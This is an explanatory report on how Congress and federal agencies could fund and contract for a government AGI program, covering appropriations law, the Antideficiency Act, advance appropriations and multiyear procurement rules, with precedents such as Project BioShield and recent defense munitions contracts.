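# Paying for a Government AGI Program: Other Transaction Agreements, Multiyear Contracts and Advance Appropriations

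## What the Commission asked for, and how federal money becomes a contract

The United States government buys most of its advanced technology from private companies. To do so, an agency needs money, which only Congress can provide, and a legal agreement that commits the money to a particular company. Both come in several forms, and the forms an agency uses have a considerable effect on how much the government pays and how easily it can withdraw.

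The same rules would apply if the government set out to buy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does any mental work at least as well as people do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed that the government do this. The USCC is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of American trade with China. Its 12 members hold hearings, take briefings and send lawmakers a yearly list of recommendations. They cannot pass laws or fund programs, and Congress can ignore their recommendations.

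### The 2024 request

The AGI program stands first among the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which the commissioners approved unanimously. Congress, they wrote, should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. (The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.) They asked for two specific actions:

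- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with associated funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others".
- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem.

Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it before unrated ones. Orders rated DX also take priority over those with the ordinary rating, DO. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes DX as the mark of highest national priority. For an AGI program, the rating would matter wherever demand exceeds suppliers' capacity, as with advanced chips or the transformers that connect a data center to the grid. But the rating provides no funding, and it helps each buyer less as more buyers hold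 it. A rating for the whole AI ecosystem could give many orders the same top priority.

The Commission's definition of AGI would be hard to use in a contract. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equals a competent person in every field but beats the best specialists in none meets the first requirement but not the second. This hardly matters in a policy report, but in an agreement that pays on delivery, it determines whether the company gets its money. The Commission has not tightened the wording since, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, still relies on the 2024 definition.

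The request does not specify a contract type, a sum of money or an agency to run the program. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters report from the day of release, noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships without offering specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios in early 2025, "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." He cited the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as precedents, and by his account both consisted of contracts with industry.

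Even the term "multiyear contracting" is ambiguous. At the Department of Defense (DOD), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, it means multiyear procurement, in which one contract covers two to five years of purchases. Congress approves each use separately, as the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2024) explains. A "broad" authority for the whole executive branch would have to be something else. The commissioners may have wanted a general permission to sign long contracts, or they may only have wanted the companies to be able to count on steady business. The text fits either reading, so whoever drafts the law will have to choose.

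Kuiken argued for speed at a hearing on the report, saying that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). Critics disputed the premise, and the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". When Axios raised the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way and said that most people would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. That answer does not address what safety conditions, if any, the contracts should carry, and the recommendation contains none.

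### What has come of it by December 2026

Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no federal program dedicated to acquiring AGI. The Commission seems to have stopped making the request in public, since none of the published items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeats it. One item, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex and could include the request.

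The 2025 list is also much more specific about how the government should buy things. For biotechnology, the commissioners wanted binding multi-year procurement commitments across federal agencies. For drones, they wanted a government-owned factory run by a competitively selected contractor. They were evidently able to specify a purchasing arrangement, which makes it more likely that they left one out of the AGI request deliberately, as Kuiken's remark suggests.

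The latest report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026, with Kuiken now vice chair. It devotes a chapter to China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary, the 30 recommendations include security reviews for some uses of Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). Another would require exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention an AGI program, but it does not cover all 30 recommendations.

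The executive branch has instead focused on the Genesis Mission, the largest federal AI project, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal website, describes it as an effort by 15 agencies to apply AI to science, working with industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories. The site uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, including lessons for schoolchildren, rather than machines that outthink people.

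In July 2026 agencies committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million a project, so the money is spread widely rather than concentrated in one program. On the same day the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The president has since announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but an announcement of that kind puts no money under contract.

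The companies that the Commission wanted to pay have since changed their position on racing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to slow down, OpenAI halted training runs for its strongest models, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with the president. It also reports that two AI safety bills stalled when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track them. A program on the 2024 model would now have to find companies willing to move fast, or pay companies for something other than speed.

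### From authorization to payment

If Congress went ahead, the money would follow the sequence listed by the Congressional Research Service: authorization, appropriation, obligation and outlays.

An authorization is a law that creates a program or lets an agency run one, and it often includes a suggested spending level. Congress passes one for the military each year, the National Defense Authorization Act. An authorization usually provides no money to spend, so an agency with a $10 billion authorization still needs an appropriation before it can buy servers.

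The money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit and spend public funds up to a set amount, for a set purpose and within a set period. An urgent need does not let the government spend one agency's research money on a data center, and money whose period has run out cannot fund a new contract. After the law passes, the White House budget office releases the funds to agencies in portions, so the full amount may not be available at once.

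An obligation is a legally binding commitment of appropriated money. The government usually makes one when an authorized official signs a contract. This step matters most to a company because the government must then pay if the company performs, and can withdraw only on the terms of the agreement.

The outlay is the payment itself, which can come years after the obligation. An agency might sign for a computing cluster in 2027 and still be paying for it in 2031, so a year's spending figures are a poor guide to what the government promised that year. News reports can also leave it unclear what stage the money has reached. One account describes the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission as "pledged" and another as "committed," and neither word shows whether anyone has signed a contract for it.

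### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act, a group of provisions dating back to 1870, enforces this sequence. In the nineteenth century, agencies, especially military ones, often ran up bills and then presented them to Congress, which felt obliged to pay because suppliers had already delivered in good faith. The Act bars federal officials from committing more money than an appropriation contains. It also bars them from signing a contract to pay money before Congress has appropriated it, "unless authorized by law". Officials who violate either ban face discipline at work, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The agency must report each violation to the president and Congress.

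An agency that holds one year's money cannot promise a company five years of purchases, which is a considerable constraint on a long and expensive program. Agencies usually work around this by using a contract with options, under which the agency buys one year of work and keeps the right, but not the duty, to buy more. This satisfies the Act because the agency is not committed to the later years until it exercises the option. However, the company bears the risk, since it may have to build a data center for a customer that can stop buying after twelve months.

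The same ban applies to promises to pay with no upper limit. Unless a statute allows it, an agency cannot promise an AI developer unlimited coverage for losses if the developer's model causes harm, because no appropriation is certain to be large enough. Developers are quite likely to ask for this coverage because people disagree about how much harm AI could cause in the worst case.

The words "unless authorized by law" allow Congress to make exceptions. It can pass a statute that lets an agency sign a contract before receiving the appropriation, which budget lawyers call contract authority. The Commission's "broad multiyear contracting authority" could mean this. If so, it is a large request, because a later Congress would have to pay for commitments that officials had already made. But the Commission added "and associated funding", which suggests that it expected the money to come with the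 authority. A bill that copied the recommendation word for word would not settle which meaning applies.

### What an ordinary federal contract involves

The standard agreement is a FAR contract, named after the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules that most executive agencies follow when they buy goods and services. The administration ordered a rewrite of the regulation in April 2025, but the outline below is based largely on statutes, which the rewrite could not repeal.

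Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, can sign a contract. The officer normally announces what the agency wants and how it will judge offers, and lets any qualified company compete. The law allows exceptions, such as when only one company can do the work or the need is unusually urgent. A company that loses can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which often delays the work while GAO decides.

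The government pays contractors in one of two broad ways. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers for an agreed sum and bears any overrun. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top, and so bears most of any overrun. Agencies tend to use cost reimbursement when nobody can estimate the work in advance, which seems to be true of building an AI system that does not yet exist.

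When a large purchase has no real competition to set the price, the company may have to give the government certified cost or pricing data, which is cost information that the company certifies as accurate, complete and current before the two sides agree on a price. If the data are defective, the government can recover money. Products and services sold on the commercial market are exempt. The exemption would probably cover access to a model that a company already sells to the public, but not a system built to government order.

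Finally, the government can end a FAR contract whenever it chooses, but it must pay for the work done and reasonable closing costs. Companies used to ordinary commercial deals often find these terms burdensome. That is one reason Congress has allowed DOD to use other transaction (OT) agreements, which the parties negotiate outside the FAR.

### Funding approach and contracting mechanism

The Congressional Research Service warns that discussions of defense procurement often confuse funding approaches with contracting mechanisms. A funding approach is a way for Congress to appropriate money, and a contracting mechanism is a way for an agency to put that money under contract. Choosing one does not dictate the choice of the other.

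The table shows how DOD's weapon programs had combined these funding and contracting methods as of December 2024. Full funding means Congress provides the entire cost of an item in the year of purchase, while incremental funding provides it in installments. An advance appropriation is money Congress approves now that becomes available only in a later fiscal year. Block buy contracting resembles multiyear procurement but is authorized by a special provision for the individual program.

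| | Full funding | Incremental funding | Advance appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual contracting | Most programs | A few, mainly large warships | None listed |
| Multiyear procurement | Selected programs | None listed | None listed |
| Block buy contracting | Some submarines, coastal combat ships and oilers | Two aircraft carriers | None listed |

Nearly every weapon program in this list is in the top left corner, where Congress provides full funding and DOD signs contracts one year at a time. The exceptions are mostly ships, which take years to build and cost billions apiece. An AGI program would also take years and cost billions, but nobody has a finished design to order from. The right-hand column is empty, so a drafter who wants advance appropriations for an AGI program has no weapon program in this list to copy.

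Suppose an agency wants computing capacity at $2 billion a year for five years. Congress could appropriate all $10 billion at the start, to remain available until spent, or $2 billion each year. Separately, the agency could sign a new contract every year or a single contract for all five.

If the agency has the full $10 billion, the Antideficiency Act does not prevent it from signing a five-year contract, though it may prefer to buy one year at a time if it expects prices to fall. With only $2 billion, a firm five-year contract would commit $8 billion that Congress has not provided, so the agency would need a statute that permits it. The company therefore cannot assume that "multiyear" money will bring it a long contract, or that a long contract is fully funded. The Commission asked for authority and funding together, but Congress would have to write them as separate provisions, possibly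 in separate bills from different committees.

Anyone weighing an instrument for such a program, whether a way of funding or a type of agreement, can put the same three questions to it:

1. How long does it bind the government, and what would the government owe if it stopped early?
2. How does the agency choose the company, and on what basis does it pay?
3. What does Congress see, both before the agency signs and while the work is under way?

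## Choosing how Congress provides the money

When Congress funds a program, it must decide how long the agency has to commit the money and whether to provide it in one vote or several. A few words in the appropriation usually settle both points, and they also determine what a later Congress must do to stop the program.

### How long the money lasts

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2028 begins in October 2027. An annual appropriation lasts one fiscal year unless the law specifies another period, according to *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

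Suppose Congress provides $600 million for AI chips in fiscal year 2028, but talks with the chipmaker drag on and the agency has signed for only $450 million by September 30, 2028.

- **One-year money:** The agency can no longer use the other $150 million for new contracts.
- **Multi-year money:** If the law adds "to remain available until September 30, 2030", the agency has two more years to sign.
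- **No-year money:** If the law says "to remain available until expended", the $150 million stays with the agency until it uses the money or Congress takes it back.

The deadline applies to signing contracts. DOD usually has one year to sign contracts for operations, two for research, three for most equipment and five for ships. Agencies generally then have another five years to pay the bills. A longer signing period would let an AGI program wait for a better chip instead of buying whatever is available before the money expires in September, but it would also let money sit unused.

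### Full funding and incremental funding

Since the 1950s, Congress has required full funding (the whole cost up front) for the weapons and equipment that DOD buys with procurement money. For a computing center that takes three years to build, with $2 billion of work each year, Congress would vote the full $6 billion in 2028 and DOD would sign a contract for the complete center. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Navy Ship Procurement* calls this "one decision for one pot of money".

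Under incremental funding, Congress appropriates $2 billion in 2028 and work begins. The builders then need Congress to vote for more money in 2029 and again in 2030. If the 2029 vote fails, the government is left with a computing center that is only one-third built.

Congress had funded weapons this way before the 1950s and came to dislike it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*, also from 2007, describes the "camel's-nose-under-the-tent" problem, in which DOD could start an item without telling Congress its full price, or perhaps without knowing it. A later Congress then had to pay the rest or waste the first installment, and stopping and restarting work raised the price. Full funding was also meant to make costs easier to follow. In 1995 Congress approved $546.4 million for two military cargo ships through a fund outside the full funding rule, and DOD spread the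 money across 16 ships.

Incremental funding keeps a very expensive item from pushing other programs out of a single year's budget, and it lets a later Congress stop paying for something the country no longer needs. It also suits advanced technology whose final cost nobody can predict, such as AGI.

The full funding rule might not cover an AGI program, because Congress can fund research in increments. A program to build something that does not yet exist would probably start in a research account, even if most of the money went to buildings and chips. The Navy has tried to buy ships this way. Congress let it use research money for the first two coastal combat ships but refused to allow this for the first of a new class of destroyers. A drafter who wants Congress to see and approve the full price of a computing center at the start should therefore write that requirement into the law.

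### Advance appropriations

With advance appropriations, Congress votes once for money that becomes available in installments. Congress would approve all $6 billion for the computing center in the fiscal 2028 appropriations act. The first $2 billion would be available that fiscal year, another $2 billion on October 1, 2028, and the last $2 billion a year later.

The Congressional Research Service calls this "a legislatively locked-in form of incremental funding". The installments look the same as before, but Congress does not have to vote again to provide the later ones. The White House budget office still counts this as full funding because Congress has enacted enough money to finish the item, even if the agency cannot use all of it at once. Under ordinary incremental funding, the agency can only expect $4 billion of the $6 billion, because Congress has not yet enacted it.

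| | Votes needed | Available in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | If Congress does nothing after the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding in the first year | One | $6 billion, then nothing | The agency can finish the center |
| Incremental funding | Three | $2 billion each year | Work stops when the first $2 billion runs out |
| Advance appropriations | One | $2 billion each year | The agency can finish the center |

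The budget office nevertheless prefers that Congress provide the whole sum in the first year. When only a third of the price appears in that year's budget, the project looks cheaper than its rivals, and the remaining installments leave less money for everything else in later years. The builders may also have to stop work until October if they use up the first $2 billion by July.

In 2001, some Navy officials wanted advance appropriations for ships. The House Appropriations Committee said it was "dismayed" and wrote a ban into its bill, but the final law left it out. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that spreading the payments lets the Navy start many more ships in the near term, but mostly by moving payments into later years. The actual saving might be enough to buy 21 ships instead of 20.

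A drafter should also not confuse advance appropriations with advance procurement, which is a down payment on parts that take a long time to make. An AGI program might want advance procurement for power equipment.

### Who has to act to stop the program

A program funded by annual votes needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree every year, unless Congress can override a veto. Any one of them can usually stop the program by refusing.

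With advance appropriations, the program continues unless Congress passes a rescission, a law that cancels money it has already provided. The president can veto a rescission, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president who wants the program could therefore keep it going with the support of just over a third of either chamber, even if majorities in both opposed it. Full funding in the first year has much the same effect, provided the money does not expire before the agency signs an agreement.

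This protection has limits. Congress can attach a rescission to a spending bill that the president badly needs, or trim an installment, as it did in its 2012 housing appropriations by cancelling $650 million of a $4 billion advance for rental assistance. But a rescission is far less useful once the agency has signed contracts, because the government then owes whatever their terms provide, including any cancellation ceiling (the most it would owe for ending a multiyear contract early).

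Public broadcasting shows how quickly the protection can fail. From 1975 Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, to keep programming decisions out of the yearly budget fight. In June 2025 President Trump asked lawmakers to cancel a package of spending that included nearly $1.1 billion they had already provided to the corporation for 2026 and 2027. Such requests can pass the Senate by a simple majority. In July the Senate approved most of the package by 51 votes to 48 and the House followed by 216 to 213, as Fortune (2025) reported. The corporation announced on August 1 that it would wind down.

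An AGI program with advance appropriations would be fairly safe from a hostile Congress while a friendly president was in office, but much less safe from a new president whose party also controlled Congress.

A president can also withhold money without a new law. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows a president who proposes a rescission to withhold the funds for 45 days while Congress considers it. In August 2025 the administration proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. GAO considers the tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while litigation continued. This tactic does not work on no-year money because that money does not expire.

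### Late budgets and shutdowns

Congress often fails to pass its annual spending bills by October 1. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. The November 2025 resolution, *119th Congress Public Law 37*, provided money at the previous year's rate for activities that agencies had carried out that year.

This formula delays new programs and the growth of existing ones. If an AGI program received $2 billion in 2028 and planned to spend $4 billion in 2029, it would continue at the $2 billion rate until Congress passed the full bill. A program due to start in 2029 would have to wait. The 2025 resolution also barred DOD from using the new fiscal year's money to start research programs or speed up production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

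If Congress passes neither kind of law, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down. Fiscal year 2026 began with a 42-day lapse, and a second, much shorter one followed at the end of January. DOD entered the first lapse with $382.4 billion in unexpired funds that it had not yet committed. It could keep using that money for the purposes Congress had set, including research and procurement. An advance appropriation offers similar protection because the next installment becomes available on October 1 even if Congress has not passed new funding. But the officials who manage the contracts may still depend on annual funding.

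The problem has come up again for fiscal year 2027. Current funding expires on December 11, and one senator on the Appropriations Committee expects another continuing resolution until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Under the usual terms of such a resolution, a new AGI program could not begin before then unless Congress made an exception.

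### Scoring and the limits on advance appropriations

Scoring means recording a bill's cost against the budget limits for each year. Money counts in the first year an agency can commit it. Full funding of the computing center therefore adds $6 billion to the 2028 total, while advance appropriations add $2 billion to each of three years. If the 2028 limit is tight, Congress can use advance appropriations to keep $4 billion of the cost out of that year's total.

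In the 1990s, lawmakers worried that advance appropriations were a way around spending caps. The budget resolution for 2001 limited them to $23.5 billion, the total already in use, which left no room for new ones. (A budget resolution is Congress's own spending plan, which the president does not sign.) The Congressional Research Service found that the limits ranged from about $23 billion to $28 billion a year through 2019, and that some resolutions allowed advances only for listed accounts.

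For an AGI program, $4 billion in advances would take up a seventh of a $28 billion limit, in competition with schools and housing. A drafter would need to check the limit for that year and might have to get a new account added to the list. The limit is enforced only if a member objects, and either chamber can waive the rule. In the Senate, the early versions required three-fifths of all members to approve a waiver.

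### Project BioShield

Project BioShield is probably the closest precedent for a government trying to buy technology that does not yet exist. It pays for vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, which have few buyers apart from governments. The 2004 homeland security appropriations act put $5.593 billion into a reserve fund that would last until September 2013. Officials could commit no more than $3.418 billion of it in the first five years. The idea was to show companies that the government would have the money when their products were ready.

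In 2004 the government signed the program's first large contract, agreeing to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. It ended the contract in December 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial. Although the reserve fund guaranteed a buyer, the program paid mainly on delivery. This protected taxpayers but left small companies to finance years of development themselves.

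Later Congresses also moved more than $2 billion of the fund to other work, much of it earlier-stage drug development. When the ten years ended, lawmakers went back to annual appropriations, beginning with $255 million for 2014, less than half the original fund's yearly average.

### The 2021 infrastructure law

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, passed in November 2021, used advance appropriations on a far larger scale. It funded dozens of programs in yearly installments through fiscal year 2026. Bridges received $27.5 billion, at $5.5 billion a year, and a program to help states build electric vehicle chargers received $5 billion, at $1 billion a year. Congress designated the money as emergency spending, which kept it outside the usual budget limits.

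The installments kept arriving after party control changed in the House in 2023 and in the Senate and White House in 2025. But in February 2025 the Transportation Department suspended its approval of the states' charging plans, so states could not commit new money. GAO concluded in May that the department had broken the Impoundment Control Act, and in June a federal judge ordered the department to restore access to the money for a group of states that had sued. The department reopened the program in August under new guidance.

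Companies selling chargers lost about six months despite a five-year appropriation. An AI developer relying on advance appropriations would face the same risk until it had a signed agreement.

### The 2025 reconciliation law

The newest and largest precedent for defense is a law Congress passed in July 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. It was the first use of reconciliation to give DOD extra money. *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the total at $156.2 billion, including a small share for nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department. Agencies can commit the money until September 30, 2029 and pay bills from it through fiscal year 2034.

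These are multi-year appropriations rather than advance appropriations, because the whole sum became available in fiscal year 2025. The law does not divide it into yearly portions, and DOD planned to use $113.3 billion in fiscal year 2026. By February 2026 the department had reportedly drawn up a plan to distribute the rest. Five-year money may therefore not give a company five years of steady orders.

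Congress also gave up some of its usual control. Annual defense bills come with tables that tie the money to specific programs, but this law had none. Earlier versions would have required DOD to report how it planned to divide the funds, but that provision was dropped after the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of it broke the rules for reconciliation. The chairs of the two armed services committees then asked for a plan by late August. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOD reportedly sent a partial, classified plan in October that covered about $90 billion.

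AI received only a small part of the money. The House text, as recorded in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), a database entry, had four items explicitly for AI:

- $250 million to advance "the artificial intelligence ecosystem"
- $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command
- $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems
- $124 million for AI at DOD's test resource center

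Together they come to $769 million, about half a percent of the defense total. The signed law kept the Cyber Command item. It also funded an Energy Department effort to prepare scientific data and seed "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, but only through September 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. None of this amounts to an AGI program, but it shows that Congress can put AI money into a reconciliation bill. Congress may soon have another chance to do so. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels 2026) lists reconciliation legislation among the business awaiting Congress after the midterm elections.

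### Stable money or annual votes

The main argument for committing money early is that companies need time to invest. A manufacturer that expects several years of orders can train workers and expand its plant. If it has only one year's order, its parent company may refuse to pay for either. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about long contracts. The same reasoning applies to funding, because a long contract is worth less to a company if Congress must vote on the money each year.

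The argument is probably weaker for leading AI companies than for shipyards, because the AI companies already build data centers for commercial customers and could use or sell much of the capacity if the government withdrew. Stable federal money would matter more for things that only the government wants, such as computing sites secure enough for classified work.

Supporters of annual votes argue that they are Congress's most reliable control. Officials who need money every year have to explain how they spent the previous year's. Lawmakers can change the terms or refuse the money, and no president can veto a decision not to appropriate. Congress has sometimes given up that leverage deliberately, as when its leaders helped hide the original Manhattan Project's money in other accounts.

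This control seems especially valuable for AGI because so much could change within a few years. The first cost estimate would be little better than a guess, a private company might build AGI first, and researchers might find the system too dangerous to finish. With annual funding, supporters would then have to persuade Congress to continue the program, while with advance appropriations, opponents would have to find the votes to stop it. Abandoning a half-built program would be costly under either method.

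Annual votes are a crude control, however. The 42-day lapse in 2025 was unrelated to the merits of any particular research program, and a continuing resolution keeps good and bad programs alike at last year's funding level. Congress could reduce this problem and still vote every year by making each year's money available for two or three years, so a late budget would not immediately stop the work.

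## Signing for several years at once: multiyear procurement and block buys

No matter how Congress provides the money, DOD has to decide whether to sign contracts for one year at a time, as it normally does, or use multiyear procurement, which can cover up to five years.

The Congressional Research Service explains the difference with an imaginary program to buy 20 aircraft, four a year from fiscal year 2025 to 2029. Under annual contracting, Congress funds four aircraft in 2025, DOD signs a contract for those four, and both repeat the process each year. Under multiyear procurement, DOD signs one contract for all 20 aircraft in 2025. Congress still provides the money one year at a time, so when DOD signs, it has funds for only the first four.

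The contract complies with the Antideficiency Act because the later purchases depend on future appropriations. If Congress does not fund the 2027 aircraft, DOD must renegotiate, suspend or end the contract, and it may owe the manufacturer a cancellation payment. Under a contract with options, DOD could decline to buy the next four aircraft and owe nothing.

A long contract can lower the price by encouraging the manufacturer to invest and by letting it buy parts in bulk, for example by ordering all 20 engines in the first year or two. Procurement officials call such a bulk order an economic order quantity purchase. The government then pays for engines years before Congress funds the aircraft that will use them. This is probably why the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists multiyear procurement among the exceptions to full funding.

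### The tests a purchase must pass

The permanent statute, section 3501 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers DOD, the Coast Guard and NASA. The current text, *Multiyear contracts*, requires the agency head to make several findings before signing.

A multiyear contract must save money compared with annual contracts, or provide stability for the defense industry that annual contracts could not. Congress has repeatedly relaxed the savings test. In 2015 it changed "substantial savings" to "significant savings", which lawmakers estimated at more than $250 million, even if that was less than 10 percent of the price. In December 2025 it removed "significant", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, so any saving now seems to be enough. Older guides to the statute still describe the stricter test.

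The estimates of cost and savings must be realistic. For programs that Congress has specifically authorized, the secretary of defense must also certify that a cost analysis supports the findings and that the program has not had a critical cost overrun, as defined by law.

DOD must expect its minimum need to stay substantially unchanged, in both total quantity and rate of purchase. It must also reasonably expect to keep requesting enough money to avoid cancelling the contract.

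The item needs a stable design without excessive technical risk. In practice, the manufacturer has usually built at least a few items to the design, or one if the item is a ship, and DOD has concluded from testing and using them that no substantial changes are needed. The secretary must also certify that the manufacturer has delivered enough finished items at or below the estimated cost to show that the estimate is realistic.

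Finally, the contract must be a fixed-price type, which rules out cost reimbursement.

The secretary can make the certification even if some conditions are not met, by explaining why exceptional circumstances justify the contract. No one below the under secretary for acquisition can make that decision. The exception applies to the certification, but a separate part of the statute still requires the head of the agency to find that the design is stable. An AGI program that relied on the exception to buy a system with no design would have weak legal support.

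### Two acts and several notices

A multiyear DOD contract worth more than $500 million needs specific approval in two laws: an appropriations act and a second law, usually the National Defense Authorization Act. Different committees write the two laws, so the program needs the support of both.

DOD must also notify the defense committees:

- 30 days before it signs a contract with more than $20 million of bulk parts purchases in any one year
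- 30 days before it signs a contract with more than $20 million in possible costs that it has not funded
- 30 days before it signs a contract with a cancellation ceiling above $100 million
- 10 days before it terminates a multiyear contract

These notices give lawmakers time to object, but the committees do not have to approve the contract again. Ten days' notice of a termination leaves Congress very little time to save a program that an administration wants to end. For fiscal year 2026, both appropriations committees proposed extending the termination notice to 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

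### What the government owes if it cancels

The cancellation ceiling is the most the government would owe if it cancelled the remaining years. Suppose a company builds a $300 million production line to make transformers for government data centers under a five-year contract. It plans to recover the cost through the price of the transformers, at $60 million a year. If the government cancels after two years, the company has recovered $120 million, so the ceiling at that point might be the remaining $180 million. The ceiling would fall each year as the company recovered more.

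The cancellation payment can also cover some recurring costs, such as labor and materials. This would make canceling the contract more expensive, and Congress has tried to limit such coverage. Both committees' appropriations bills for fiscal year 2026 would have barred cancellation terms that covered recurring manufacturing costs for items Congress had not yet funded.

DOD does not have to set aside money for the full cancellation ceiling when it signs. If the ceiling is above $100 million and the budget does not cover it, DOD must tell the congressional committees how much is unfunded and assess the financial risk. If DOD later cancels, it can pay from the contract's original appropriation, from uncommitted money for the same type of purchase or from a new appropriation. Canceling an AI contract could therefore take money from another program.

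The Navy faced this choice with its destroyers in fiscal year 2022. Its multiyear contracts called for two ships that year, but it requested money for only one, plus $33 million to cover what it would owe for dropping the other. GAO found that DOD's rules did not require the Navy to explain such decisions to the defense committees. Congress eventually funded more ships than the Navy had requested. The cancellation cost did not stop the Navy from trying to cut the order, probably because $33 million was small compared with the price of a destroyer.

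Multiyear contracts can also shift budget cuts onto other programs. If Congress needs to reduce procurement spending, programs without cancellation payments are easier to cut, even if they are more useful. Several large AI contracts could shift cuts onto the rest of an agency's budget in this way.

### How much multiyear contracts save

DOD usually estimates that a proposed multiyear contract will save 5 to 10 percent, although estimates have ranged from less than 5 percent to more than 15 percent. DOD's own cost analysts, who had assessed four aircraft programs by 2012 (the F/A-18 fighter, the V-22 tilt-rotor and two helicopters), put the savings lower, at 2 to 8 percent.

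Even those figures are estimates. The analysts compared the contractor's multiyear offer with their own estimate of what annual contracts would have cost. DOD never signs the annual contracts, so nobody can observe their price. Prices also change during a multiyear contract for unrelated reasons.

In 2008 GAO found that DOD had no formal way to compare the results of multiyear contracts with the original expectations and made few efforts to confirm the savings. By then Congress had authorized multiyear procurement for about 140 programs over 25 years, counting some more than once.

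Savings of a few percent seem plausible for a mature product, but the evidence is too weak to assume an AI contract would save as much. On $10 billion of computing equipment, the analysts' range would mean savings of $200 million to $800 million. A fall in chip prices could easily cancel out those savings. If DOD fixed the price in 2028 to save 5 percent and the same computing power cost 20 percent less in 2029, DOD would have done better to wait.

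### How Congress relaxed the rules for missiles

Congress has relaxed these rules for munitions purchases it considered urgent. In December 2022, as the war in Ukraine used up American stocks, lawmakers authorized multiyear contracts for 17 types of munitions and related equipment, including 864,000 artillery shells and 700 rocket launchers.

DOD did not use all of this authority, partly because it expected only limited savings. The Senate Armed Services Committee thought steady orders were valuable apart from any savings because they let manufacturers plan. In December 2023 Congress therefore amended the permanent statute so that a multiyear contract can qualify on grounds of industrial stability, even if it saves nothing.

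Congress went further in section 804 of the fiscal year 2026 authorization act, which became law in December 2025. The section requires DOD to request multiyear authority for any major system that has reached full-rate production and will stay there for at least five years, unless the threat has changed so much that DOD no longer needs the system. *Key Elements of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Vallone, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning multiyear procurement "from exception to default", at the risk of friction with the appropriations committees. The requirement would not help an AGI program, which has nothing in full-rate production.

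The act also authorized multiyear contracts for ten categories of munitions and relaxed several rules for them:

- Contracts for Tomahawk, THAAD and PAC-3 MSE missiles can last up to seven years instead of five.
- The secretary does not have to certify the cost analysis, the absence of a critical cost overrun or the delivery of enough finished items at the expected cost.
- Manufacturers can replace obsolete parts or make the missiles easier to produce, if the contract allows for this and DOD briefs the committees 180 days beforehand.

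The fixed-price requirement and the basic finding of a stable design remain. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that these provisions are meant to give contractors more certainty when they plan and invest.

The appropriations committees were less willing. DOD had asked late in the process for $28.8 billion for multiyear contracts covering 13 munitions. The committees added $1.8 billion and approved eight munitions, according to Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026). They complained that DOD had not provided documents showing that the munitions met the legal tests, and they required a report every six months until the last weapon arrives.

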